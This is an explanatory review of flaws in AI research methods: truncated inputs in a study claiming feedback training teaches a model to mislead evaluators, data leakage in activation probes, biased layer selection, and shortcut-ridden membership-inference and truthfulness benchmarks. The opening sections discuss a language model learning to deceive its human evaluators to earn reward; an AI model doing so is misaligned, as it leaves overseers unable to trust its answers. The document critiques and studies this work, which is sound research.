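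The rerun leaves two larger gaps. It did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the model trained on full articles would mislead people less. It also covered only one of the three experiments. The task-specific reward model used in another experiment had also been trained without the articles, so it probably had the same weakness, but nobody has tested this.

### Error or design choice

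Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the post that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision, and that earlier studies had also withheld articles from judges. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. On the shortened articles, they answered that popular training software commonly cuts inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They stood by their claim but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

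Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier studies gave their judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two opposing models. They also object that the paper never mentions these limits, which suggests to them that the limits were bugs.

That objection is slightly too strong. A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, with no article. But the same table omits the article from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for abbreviations.

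The defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the trained model. Hiding the article from the reward model imitates a hurried person, though crudely, since the study's own evaluators could search the article for three minutes. Hiding most of it from the trained model imitates no human weakness, and the defence of it in the reply is practical. Whatever they intended, Wen and colleagues did not know that their starting model nearly always answered B, so they missed at least one consequence of the set-up.

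Whether the set-up was "standard" matters because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about articles would normally make sure that it can read them. If the effect needs a set-up that developers would avoid, it is weak evidence about the models they release. Chandna and colleagues still accept the general danger, writing that training on feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead and that this has already happened in released products trained on user feedback.

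### The programming experiment

The code also cut off the programming prompts at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues report that about 35% of whole prompts, which contain the problem and its tests, exceeded this limit, and that about 30% of problem descriptions were too long on their own. The model's programs were limited to 384 tokens as well.

Those limits might have encouraged the dense code that misled the evaluators. Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Compact code is less likely to exceed a length limit. Chandna and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility and would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect.

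The programming experiment also avoids the worst fault of the reading test. Its reward came from running each program on two tests, so a program had to get something right to earn it. That makes the experiment the better remaining evidence for the original claim, but it had just 10 evaluators. Wen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in the evaluators' error rate, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05.

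### A doubled marker and a setting that never arrived

A model can also receive more than the analyst assumed. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) studied models that split a passage into separate claims for fact-checking. These models sometimes replace what the passage states with information memorized in training. Yen tested whether a probe could detect this from the model's activations.

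Many models take input that begins with a special marker. The function that formats a conversation inserts this marker, and the function that then converts the text into tokens may insert another. The pipeline inserted the marker twice for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The probe's AUROC was 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59), which is consistent with chance, so an analyst would have concluded that the probe does not work on this model. Retraining the probe gave the same value because the extra marker was still there.

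Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer that the pipeline selected for the probe. Yen also found paired examples split between training and test data in the same pipeline, and declines to interpret the corrected result. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, probes using random directions had reached AUROCs of up to about 0.9 on the same kind of comparison, and Yen had not measured how well random directions do on Mistral. The change shows that the marker affected the result, but it doesn't show that the probe works without the marker.

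Settings can go wrong in the same way as text. Epoch AI found a hosting fault on Amazon Bedrock. Someone who had tested only the highest reasoning level during that fault would have had a plausible but mislabelled score, and no scores from other levels to compare it with.

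## Overlap between training and test data in probes of model activations

Yen's pipeline had two faults, the doubled marker and leakage between the training and test examples. Such leakage can make a probe's score far too high or, less obviously, far too low.

### What a probe's score supports

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, for example solutions to maths problems marked right or wrong. The model reads each text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, usually a list of a few thousand numbers, h. Most probes are logistic regressions. They multiply each number by a weight, add up the products and a constant b, and turn the sum into a probability:

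probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and the constant until the probability is high for examples with one label and low for examples with the other. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training, and often repeats the training and testing for every layer.

The held-back examples matter because a probe with thousands of weights can usually fit a training set of only hundreds of examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

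A probe's good score on new examples is not enough to support a claim such as "the model knows it is wrong", because the same information may be visible in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, but a second language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Kirin writes that nothing in the paper's results shows that it does.

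The label also has to match the claim. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into chains of arithmetic. On five models, probes distinguished the corrupted chains from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98. The same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance, at predicting which of the inserted errors would spoil the final answer. It would be fair, if loose, to say from these results that the model "knows there is an error in its input", but not that it "knows its answer will be wrong".

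### Paired examples with opposite labels

Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with accompanying passages. Each example has two versions. The passage contains the true answer in one version, and in the other a different name or date of the same kind replaces it, so the passage conflicts with what the model has memorised. The probe has to tell the two versions apart.

The pipeline treated the two versions of each example as separate rows and split the rows at random between the training and test sets. At layer 8, the probe was then right on only 24.4% of the test rows, while a probe that had learned nothing would be right on about half. Even with only 100 test rows, the standard error would be 5 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. When Yen kept both versions in the same set, accuracy at layer 8 was 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%.

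A made-up dataset of four rows shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first depends on the topic of the passage, and the second on whether there is a conflict. The topic has the larger effect, because the two versions of a passage share nearly all their words.

| Row | Topic | Version | Activations | Used for | Probe's score | Prediction |
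|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volcano | Conflict | (3, 1) | Training | 10 | Conflict |
| 2 | Volcano | No conflict | (3, −1) | Test | 8 | Conflict (wrong) |
| 3 | Opera | Conflict | (−3, 1) | Test | −8 | No conflict (wrong) |
| 4 | Opera | No conflict | (−3, −1) | Training | −10 | No conflict |

The direction that best separates rows 1 and 4 gives the first number a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, and a positive score means "conflict". The probe has mostly learned that volcano passages contain conflicts and opera passages don't. The opposite is true in the test rows, so accuracy there is 0%.

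If the researcher instead trains the probe on both volcano rows, the topic can't distinguish the labels because it is the same in both rows. The probe has to use the second number, and it then labels both opera rows correctly.

If rows 2 and 3 were instead reworded copies with the same labels as their originals, both volcano rows would contain a conflict and neither opera row would. The probe trained on rows 1 and 4 would then score 100% using only the topic, even if the second number were pure noise. Shared content therefore raises the score when copies have the same label as their originals and lowers it when they have the opposite label.

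In a real dataset, a random split also puts both versions of many examples in training, where their opposite labels cancel out. The problem is the training rows whose partners went into the test set, because nothing in training offsets their labels and the probe is then tested on their partners.

An analyst who reversed the probe's answers to turn 24.4% accuracy into 75.6% would also be reporting an artifact. Judging by the split that kept pairs together, the reversed probe would be right on about 44% of new examples.

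### One leak, two opposite errors

Kirin found the same kind of leakage in earlier versions of the paper on logic puzzles. Each source item produced several rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets. In one experiment, a probe had to pick the best of several candidate answers. The earlier version reported 66.9% accuracy, compared with 28% for guessing, but 195 item IDs appeared in both sets. Without those items, accuracy is 62.7%.

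The leak may not explain all of that drop. The new version also gives only partial credit for ties, which lowered the probes' results by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The IDs overlapped because they came from row numbers that repeat across the subjects of a maths dataset, so some matching IDs may have belonged to different questions.

The overlap did much more damage in a companion paper on the same family of models, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. Kirin (2026) tested whether probes could predict which of two final replies in a conversation a person had preferred. One probe used the difference between the activations for the two replies, and another classified each reply separately as chosen or rejected.

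| Probe | Accuracy, rows split at random | Accuracy, pairs kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Each reply alone | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The first probe's data contained every pair twice, once as the preferred reply minus the rejected one and once with all the signs reversed. Reversing this probe's input also reverses the sign of its score, so if it had fitted a training row, it was certain to be right on the reversed copy in the test set. For the second probe, 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training data from the same conversation with the opposite label, as in the volcano example.

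In the first version of the paper, Kirin compared the two scores and concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each reply. The key evidence was the below-chance result. But most of the 63-point gap was an artifact, because it shrinks to 0.7 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7) when pairs are kept together and both probes rank the same pairs.

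The comparison could not have settled the question even without a leak. A linear probe's score for a difference, w·(h₁ − h₂), equals w·h₁ − w·h₂, the difference between the two replies' separate scores. The two probes therefore rank pairs in the same way and differ only in how they are trained.

Kirin's first correction was also wrong. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the last reply, and the pipeline cut long conversations off at 384 tokens. In 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, this left the probe with two identical inputs, so it gave a score of exactly zero and was marked wrong. The corrected probe therefore appeared to be right on only 56.5% of pairs. Counting each tie as half correct raises this to 60.6%.

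### Which rows belong together

This kind of leakage is much older than language models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 329 papers. Of their eight types of leakage, the paired rows belong to "nonindependence between train and test samples", and duplicates are a separate type. In one of their examples, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but they tested their model on other images of the patients it was trained on.

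Kapoor and Narayanan write that leakage usually inflates performance. The scores of 24.4% and 21.75% are exceptions, which makes them harder to recognise as leakage.

Under their definition, dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. A hospital that wants to classify more images from its existing patients can fairly test on those patients. The analyst therefore has to decide what should be new in the test data. A split that keeps all samples from one kind of unit, such as a patient, on the same side may still leak information through another kind.

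Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured the effect of splitting data by the wrong unit. They trained probes to flag unsafe requests about photographs. In the benchmark MSSBench, each photograph comes with several requests, all with the same label. Even a split that keeps identical requests together leaves 702 of the 1,200 records (58.5%) sharing a photograph with the training data. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of unsafe cases under that split, but 29.9% when no photograph appeared in both the training and test data. In both cases, the threshold was set to target 5% false alarms.

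They also built a set that paired each photograph with one harmless and one harmful request. Splitting this set by request put one of each photograph's two requests in the training data and the other in the test data, and the AUROCs of probes that had memorised photographs fell to between 0.11 and 0.29.

Probe results can differ between two splits for reasons other than leakage. On another benchmark, VSCBench, only 2.0% of records shared a photograph with the training data, yet the probe's detection rate was 51.6% under one split and 41.3% under the other. Its false-alarm rate was also higher under the first split, at 5.4% against 3.0%, which may explain part of the gap.

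### Leaks that change little

A possible leak between training and test data does not always affect the result. Goel and colleagues built 1,400 chains from 500 arithmetic problems, so an ordinary split could divide the clean and corrupted versions of one problem between the training and test data. When they repeated the test with all versions of each problem on the same side of the split, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 for any of the five models.

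The four-row example suggests a reason. If the conflict affects the activations more than the topic does, row 1 could be (1, 3) and row 4 (−1, −3). A probe trained on those two rows would rely mainly on the second number and label the other two correctly. When a strong signal is the same for every problem, the probe gains little from recognising individual problems.

However, the check does not remove all overlap. All 500 problems came from twelve templates, so problems from the same template must still appear in both the training and test data. Another test partly addresses this. Goel and colleagues trained probes on four types of arithmetic error and tested them on a fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type and every model.

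Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used probes to look for the step at which a long mathematical solution became impossible to rescue. To establish where that step was, they had the model continue each solution from many points and counted how often it still succeeded. They trained one probe to predict these success rates and tested it on 818 solutions, about two thirds of which had been in its training data. At best, the probe came within two steps of the right place in about 38% of solutions, compared with 44.6% for a rule that ignores the activations and always guesses the same fraction of the way through. The overlap should have helped the probe, so it strengthens the negative result.

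The same leak makes another comparison unreliable. The probe trained on success rates beat one trained only on whether the final answer was right by 6.1 points with one set of inputs and 4.3 with another, both statistically significant. On problems absent from the success-rate probe's training data, its lead with the first set of inputs was still about 6 points, but it was significant in only one of five runs, each with fewer than 250 solutions. With the second set of inputs, the lead disappeared (34.0% against 34.2%).

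A stable headline figure can also hide a change elsewhere. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. When they split the data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with a training solution. On the smaller of their two models, the AUROC barely changed (0.817 against 0.814).

They also compared how often this probe mistook two kinds of wrong solution for right ones: those ruined by a single step and those that could still be rescued at the end. They had decided in advance to count only a difference above 8 points. The difference was 8.5 points under the leaky split and 3.7 under the clean one, so the leak would have made a failed test appear to pass. On the larger model, the difference was about 12 points under both splits.

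### Choosing a layer or threshold on the test set

Information can leak from the test data even when no example appears in both the training and test sets. If a researcher tests a probe at every layer and reports the best one, they have used the test data to choose the probe. Kapoor and Narayanan list a similar error, in which researchers use the test data to select the variables for their model.

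Suppose a model has 40 layers and none of them contains the information, so the true AUROC is 0.5 everywhere. A test set of about 67 positive and 67 negative cases gives each measured AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors at different layers are independent, the largest of the 40 will on average lie 2.16 standard errors above the true value:

0.5 + 2.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

There is also a 64% chance that the 95% confidence interval of at least one layer lies entirely above 0.5. On fresh data, the expected score of the top-scoring layer would be 0.5. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so in practice the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. A test set four times as large would halve the bias.

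Yen corrected for multiple tests when comparing a probe with random directions at 21 layers. At layer 18, the probe beat the random directions with a p-value of 0.046, which would count as significant if layer 18 were the only layer tested. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next by 20, and so on. After this correction, the p-value for layer 18 was 0.93. Only the last layer remained significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing random directions.

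The leaky split also affected the choice of layer, because Yen's earlier protocol used accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap rows as one reason to choose layer 20. On the different task that Yen cared about, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Yen has withdrawn an earlier claim about how large a model must be for the probe to transfer to that task, because the claim relied on a single selected layer. Repairing the split would not have led to a better choice, since accuracy on NQ-Swap was still higher at layer 20 (88%) than at layer 28 (82%) when pairs were kept together.

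Goel and colleagues report detection scores from the layer that scored best in the same cross-validation, which can inflate them. This can't have raised the scores much, since AUROCs were around 0.99 on every model. It also didn't inflate their near-chance scores for predicting wrong answers, because the layer used there was chosen for detection.

Test data can leak into the choice of threshold in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues moved probes from one benchmark to another and kept the old thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose as high as 79.5%. They then reset each threshold so that 5% of the harmless requests in the new data would exceed it. The false-alarm rate on those same requests was between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 configurations, because the thresholds had been chosen to make it about 5%. They acknowledge this and don't offer the result as an estimate for new data. In a separate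 experiment within single benchmarks, they set the threshold on one group of examples and measured false alarms on another, and the rate ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%.

### Grouped and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every example for testing once, which helps when data are scarce. The grouped version prevents siblings from landing on opposite sides:

1. Decide what has to be new in the test, such as the question, the photograph or the pair, and give every row the ID of its group.
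2. Divide the groups at random into five parts, called folds, keeping all rows of a group in the same fold.
3. Train the probe on four folds and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.
4. Count the groups that appear on both sides of each split. As Kirin puts it, the count must be zero.
5. Average the five scores, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups, because rows from one group are not independent.

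Sometimes rows are linked in more than one way. Two photographs may share a request, and one of them may share another request with a third photograph. In one of their datasets, Zhang and colleagues treated each set of photographs connected through such links as one group, which produced 278 groups from 578 photographs.

Grouping does not prevent the researcher from choosing the best layer on the test folds. Nested cross-validation does, by making the choice inside each training set:

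1. Set one fold aside as the outer test fold.
2. Run a grouped cross-validation on the other four folds for every layer and setting, and choose the best combination. Choose the threshold from these inner results too.
3. Train a new probe with that combination on all four folds.
4. Score it once on the outer test fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the outer test fold, and average the five scores.

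For 40 layers, this takes 40 × 4 × 5 = 800 inner probes and 5 final ones, which is practical because linear probes train quickly. In the example with 40 useless layers, the expected result is 0.5 instead of 0.61. The chosen layer may differ across the five rounds, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than any particular layer.

Every step that learns from the data, including scaling the activations, has to use only the training folds. Using a single final test set is simpler. Kirin chose the settings of its probes for right and wrong answers by cross-validation grouped by question, using only training and validation questions. One later analysis was not fully nested, because it trained a second model on probe scores, some of which came from probes trained on the test fold's labels. Kirin discloses this in an appendix. In that analysis, the probe added nothing measurable once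 several finished answers to the same question were available for comparison.

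## Tests for whether a text was in the training data

If the positive and negative examples come from different sources, a classifier can tell them apart by source, even when related rows are kept together. This fault undermined much of the research on membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to decide whether a text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied such tests as a threat to privacy, which is why researchers call them attacks. For example, showing that a patient's record helped to train a model of hospital discharges reveals that the patient was in hospital. Copyright holders now hope to use the tests as evidence that a developer trained on their books or articles, and evaluators use them to check whether a model has already seen a benchmark.

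### Scoring a text by its loss

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token k | the tokens before it).

If the model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39. Training raises the probabilities of the texts in the training set, which lowers their loss. The attack labels a text as part of the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

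To measure how well a loss-based test works, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). Suppose three members have losses of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1, and three non-members have losses of 2.2, 2.8 and 3.5. The member has the lower loss in 6 of the 9 member/non-member pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict, like a legal disclaimer. Later attacks are meant to correct for this. Zlib compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, and Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

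Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe the proper test as a game. The researcher flips a coin to choose between the members (texts in the training data) and the non-members, draws a text from that group, and uses the attack to guess which group it came from. If both groups are random samples of the same collection, only the model can provide any information about the answer. If they aren't, an attack can succeed without the model. In their example, a researcher puts the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" at the start of every member, and a program that looks for those words would score almost perfectly.

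### Old members and new non-members

Few developers disclose their training data, and fewer set aside a random sample of it for such tests. Researchers therefore have to assemble texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members) afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. BookMIA takes its members from books that GPT-3 was known to have memorised and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. The labels are probably right, since a model can't have trained on a page that did not yet exist. But the two groups differ in date, topic and wording as well as in membership.

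The Min-K% attack reached an AUROC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on BookMIA with GPT-3. These results looked like convincing evidence that the models had memorised a lot of ordinary text.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, were the first to suspect that dates affected attack scores. They found that attacks scored higher when members and non-members were further apart in time. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then built blind baselines, which use only the texts and not the model, for eight test sets. One program extracted the dates from each WikiMIA text and guessed "member" if they all fell before 2023. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.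 A classifier that used word counts identified 94.7%.

| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017; after the start of 2023 | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3; books from 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg | Old books put online before a model's release; after it | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
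| arXiv, all months | Research papers up to February 2023; March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023; March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of these margins are small, and in the last row neither method does much better than the 1% expected from guessing. On BookMIA, the blind classifier could recognise authors and characters from its own training data. When Das and colleagues kept each author's texts on one side of the split, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803, which is below the attack's 0.880 but still high enough to show that a shortcut remained.

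In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined which words distinguished the two groups. On WikiMIA, where their classifier's AUROC was 0.99, the words were mostly years such as "2014" and "2023". On BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were handled differently in the two groups of books.

The Gutenberg books came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who had tried to prevent the problem by matching the books' original publication years. The blind classifier nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.997, because the Project Gutenberg website had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, the AUROC was still 0.889. The books that went online later contained fewer racial slurs and old spellings.

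By then, researchers had tested at least ten new attacks on test sets collected in this way, according to a count by Meeus and colleagues. Other researchers had used the same sets to judge whether watermarks protect training data and whether a model had "unlearned" a text.

### What attacks achieve on matched groups

A blind classifier's success shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the attacks used it. Testing that requires running the attacks on groups without the shortcut. The Pile, a public training dataset, has a randomly chosen test portion that is left out of training. Duan and colleagues tried existing attacks on models trained on the Pile, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the size of the dataset, which the models train on only about once, and to the many near-copies that blur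 the line between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues got the same result with five newer attacks that had supposedly outperformed the old ones.

Removing the near-copies can bring the fault back. Duan and colleagues made a stricter version of their test set by dropping every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. They did not filter the members the same way, so the remaining non-members were unusually original. On this version, Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 on computer code and 0.78 on medical papers.

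Researchers have since found better ways to match the groups. Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released the training data, its shuffled order and copies of the models saved during training. They tested a copy saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts already used in training were members and texts still to come were non-members, so membership depended only on the shuffle. The four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. These results don't rule out a very weak effect, but they do rule out one close to the size of the earlier scores.

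In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected members and non-members for nine parts of the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model family, and matched them on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind classifier's AUROC was within 0.02 of chance (0.5) on every part. The best of 18 attacks was Zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUROC of 0.68.

That average combines two very different results. The more effective attacks had a mean AUROC of 0.74 to 0.90 on purpose-built sets of maths problems, and 0.50 to 0.64 on everything else, including web pages, code and research papers. On one set of school maths problems, Zlib reached 0.99 with the largest OLMo 2 model. An evaluator is therefore much more likely to detect that a model trained on a maths benchmark than a publisher is to detect that it trained on an article. Some caution is still needed, because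 Shi and colleagues also removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, and a classifier that only counts words can miss a difference in phrasing.

They also repeated the test with the same non-members but randomly chosen members, so the groups no longer matched. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUROC of the simple loss attack rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. Mismatched groups can therefore make a working attack look useless or a useless one look effective, and nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

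Attacks also improve if the attacker can train models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports an attack that compares the target with many reference models trained for the purpose. It succeeded on models of up to 1 billion parameters, though its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside auditor could hardly afford to train the reference models needed to test a large commercial model this way.

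### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

A court needs more than an AUROC. It needs to know how often the test would accuse a developer who had not used the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define this false-positive rate for a text x as

Pr[the attack flags x], when the model is trained on D without x,

where D is the rest of the training data and the probability is taken over repeated training runs. To measure it directly, someone would have to train the model many times without x and count how often the attack still flags x. An outsider doesn't know D and can't pay for the training.

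The usual substitute is to run the attack on other texts that the model can't have been trained on. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer used its articles from 2016. It runs the attack on its articles from 2024, which were published after the model was trained, and sets the threshold so that the attack flags 5% of them. The attack then flags 40% of the 2016 articles. This seemingly strong evidence could appear even if the developer never collected the newspaper, because the model was trained on thousands of other accounts of the events of 2016 and none of the events of 2024, so it predicts the older articles better. In that case, the false-positive rate for the 2016 articles is 40%, and the 5% measured on the 2024 articles doesn't apply to them.

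Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the difference between the two groups, but the test then covers only the last weeks of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected a given website long before the official cut-off, in which case none of the supposed members from that site were in the training data. Developers also sometimes add newer data without changing the official date.

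Another proposed test compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that the first book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every Harry Potter book from the training data, the model would still predict the real book better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the data would still include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The comparison was fair on the day of publication, but publishing the book changed the rest of the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found a related weakness in attacks on other models, which often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. A company accused in court could use this to discredit the auditor.

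### Inserting a random text and ranking it

The comparison becomes valid if the owner chooses the text at random and that text influences nothing else. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that a news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and include it in the page, for example in code that readers don't see. Researchers call such inserted text a canary.

Once the model is released, the publisher computes its loss on the real number and on other numbers that could have been drawn. There are a billion of them, so it draws 999 at random. Suppose three of these have a loss as low as the real number's or lower. The p-value is

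(1 + 3)/(999 + 1) = 0.004.

If the model never saw the real number, that number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 1,000, so the chance that it lands in the first four is 4 in 1,000. In general, a publisher who decides in advance to accuse the developer only if the real text ranks among the best k of N candidates has a false-positive rate of at most k/N. The publisher can calculate this limit without knowing what was in the training data or retraining the model. The limit holds even if the model is biased toward certain numbers, because the publisher drew the real number at random, independently of the model.

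The owner must insert the number before the developer collects the page, so the method can't help a writer whose book has been online for ten years. A high p-value doesn't rule out that the developer used the page, since a model may be trained on a number once and retain no trace of it. If another site copied the article along with its number, a low p-value would show that the number was in the training data but not where the developer got it.

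Other random choices can serve the same purpose. A watermark uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text, and the owner later tests whether a model favours them too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. A developer who shuffled its data at random can test whether another model derives from its own by comparing the real order with other random orders. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept as evidence long passages that a model reproduces word for word from a short prompt, because a model is very unlikely to produce those by chance.

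### What defenders of membership tests reply

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, agree that many reported successes came from shortcuts, but argue that attacks work when they combine evidence from many documents. A signal too weak to detect in one paragraph can become clear over a whole collection. However, pooling can also amplify the effect of a difference in dates, so combining a thousand articles would make the newspaper's false result more statistically significant.

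*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tries to create the missing non-members. A text generator, trained on part of the suspect collection, writes new endings for passages from the rest, and these endings serve as non-members. Because synthetic text differs from real text, the method also trains a classifier to tell them apart without the target model, then checks whether adding the target model's predictions improves the classification. This builds the blind baseline into the test. The test still depends on the classifier finding every difference that might affect the target model's predictions, and it does not obviously solve the Harry Potter problem.

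*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a formal guarantee that limits the expected share of false accusations among the texts it flags. With the limit set at 5%, the measured share was 4.94% on WikiMIA with a small Pythia model. The guarantee assumes that the known non-members used for calibration resemble the non-members among the suspect texts. WikiMIA meets this condition because all its non-members are recent. In a real dispute the suspect texts are old, but Liu and colleagues suggest calibrating on recent news articles, which repeats the newspaper's mistake because the two sets of texts differ in age.

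Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, state how much the limit on false positives rises when the assumption fails. Their method ranks a suspect document against known non-members, much as the publisher ranks its number, so 99 non-members allow p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and so on. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the actual and assumed distributions of the scores, the limit rises by δ. In the newspaper's case the limit was 5% and the true rate 40%, so δ must have been at least 0.35.

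This guarantee is more accurate, but to calculate δ an auditor needs scores for old texts that the model never saw, and those aren't available. Three of Niu and colleagues' four case studies use documents that the developers or the researchers had withheld from training. The fourth still compares books from 2021 or earlier with books from 2023.

### Shortcuts in tests of truthfulness and safety

Comparing groups that were collected in different ways causes the same problem in evaluations unrelated to training data. HaluEval QA tests whether a model can tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, which are false answers made up by a model. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, but not on the question. It reached an AUROC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers average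 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a model could do very well by preferring short answers. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and the classifier scored 0.971 on these.

On TruthfulQA, a common test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.715, mostly because of negations. That figure is harder to interpret because the questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often "No". After Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that contributed most to the pattern, 476 of 790 remained and the AUROC fell to 0.528.

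Removing one shortcut can also introduce another. In one set, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues gave each of 198 photographs one harmless and one harmful request, so the photograph alone could not be used to tell which request was harmful, but the wording could. A probe on a model that received the request with a plain grey image reached an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 with the real photograph. Leaving out pairs with obviously dangerous words made no real difference.

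They then combined safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe the scene or to act on it. Only acting on a hazardous scene counts as unsafe, so a rule that uses just the image or just the request can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A probe ranked it first in 95.8% of them, which is good evidence that the activations carry information about both the image and the request. It is weaker evidence that the model combines the two, because a probe given separately processed images and requests still reached 93.0%.

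## Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks in maths and coding benchmarks

Some of the best-known benchmarks have wrong answer keys or tasks that nobody could pass as written, so the pipeline records a failure even when the model has done good work. This fault is simpler than the one in the membership tests, where the labels were mostly right but researchers had collected the two groups of texts badly.

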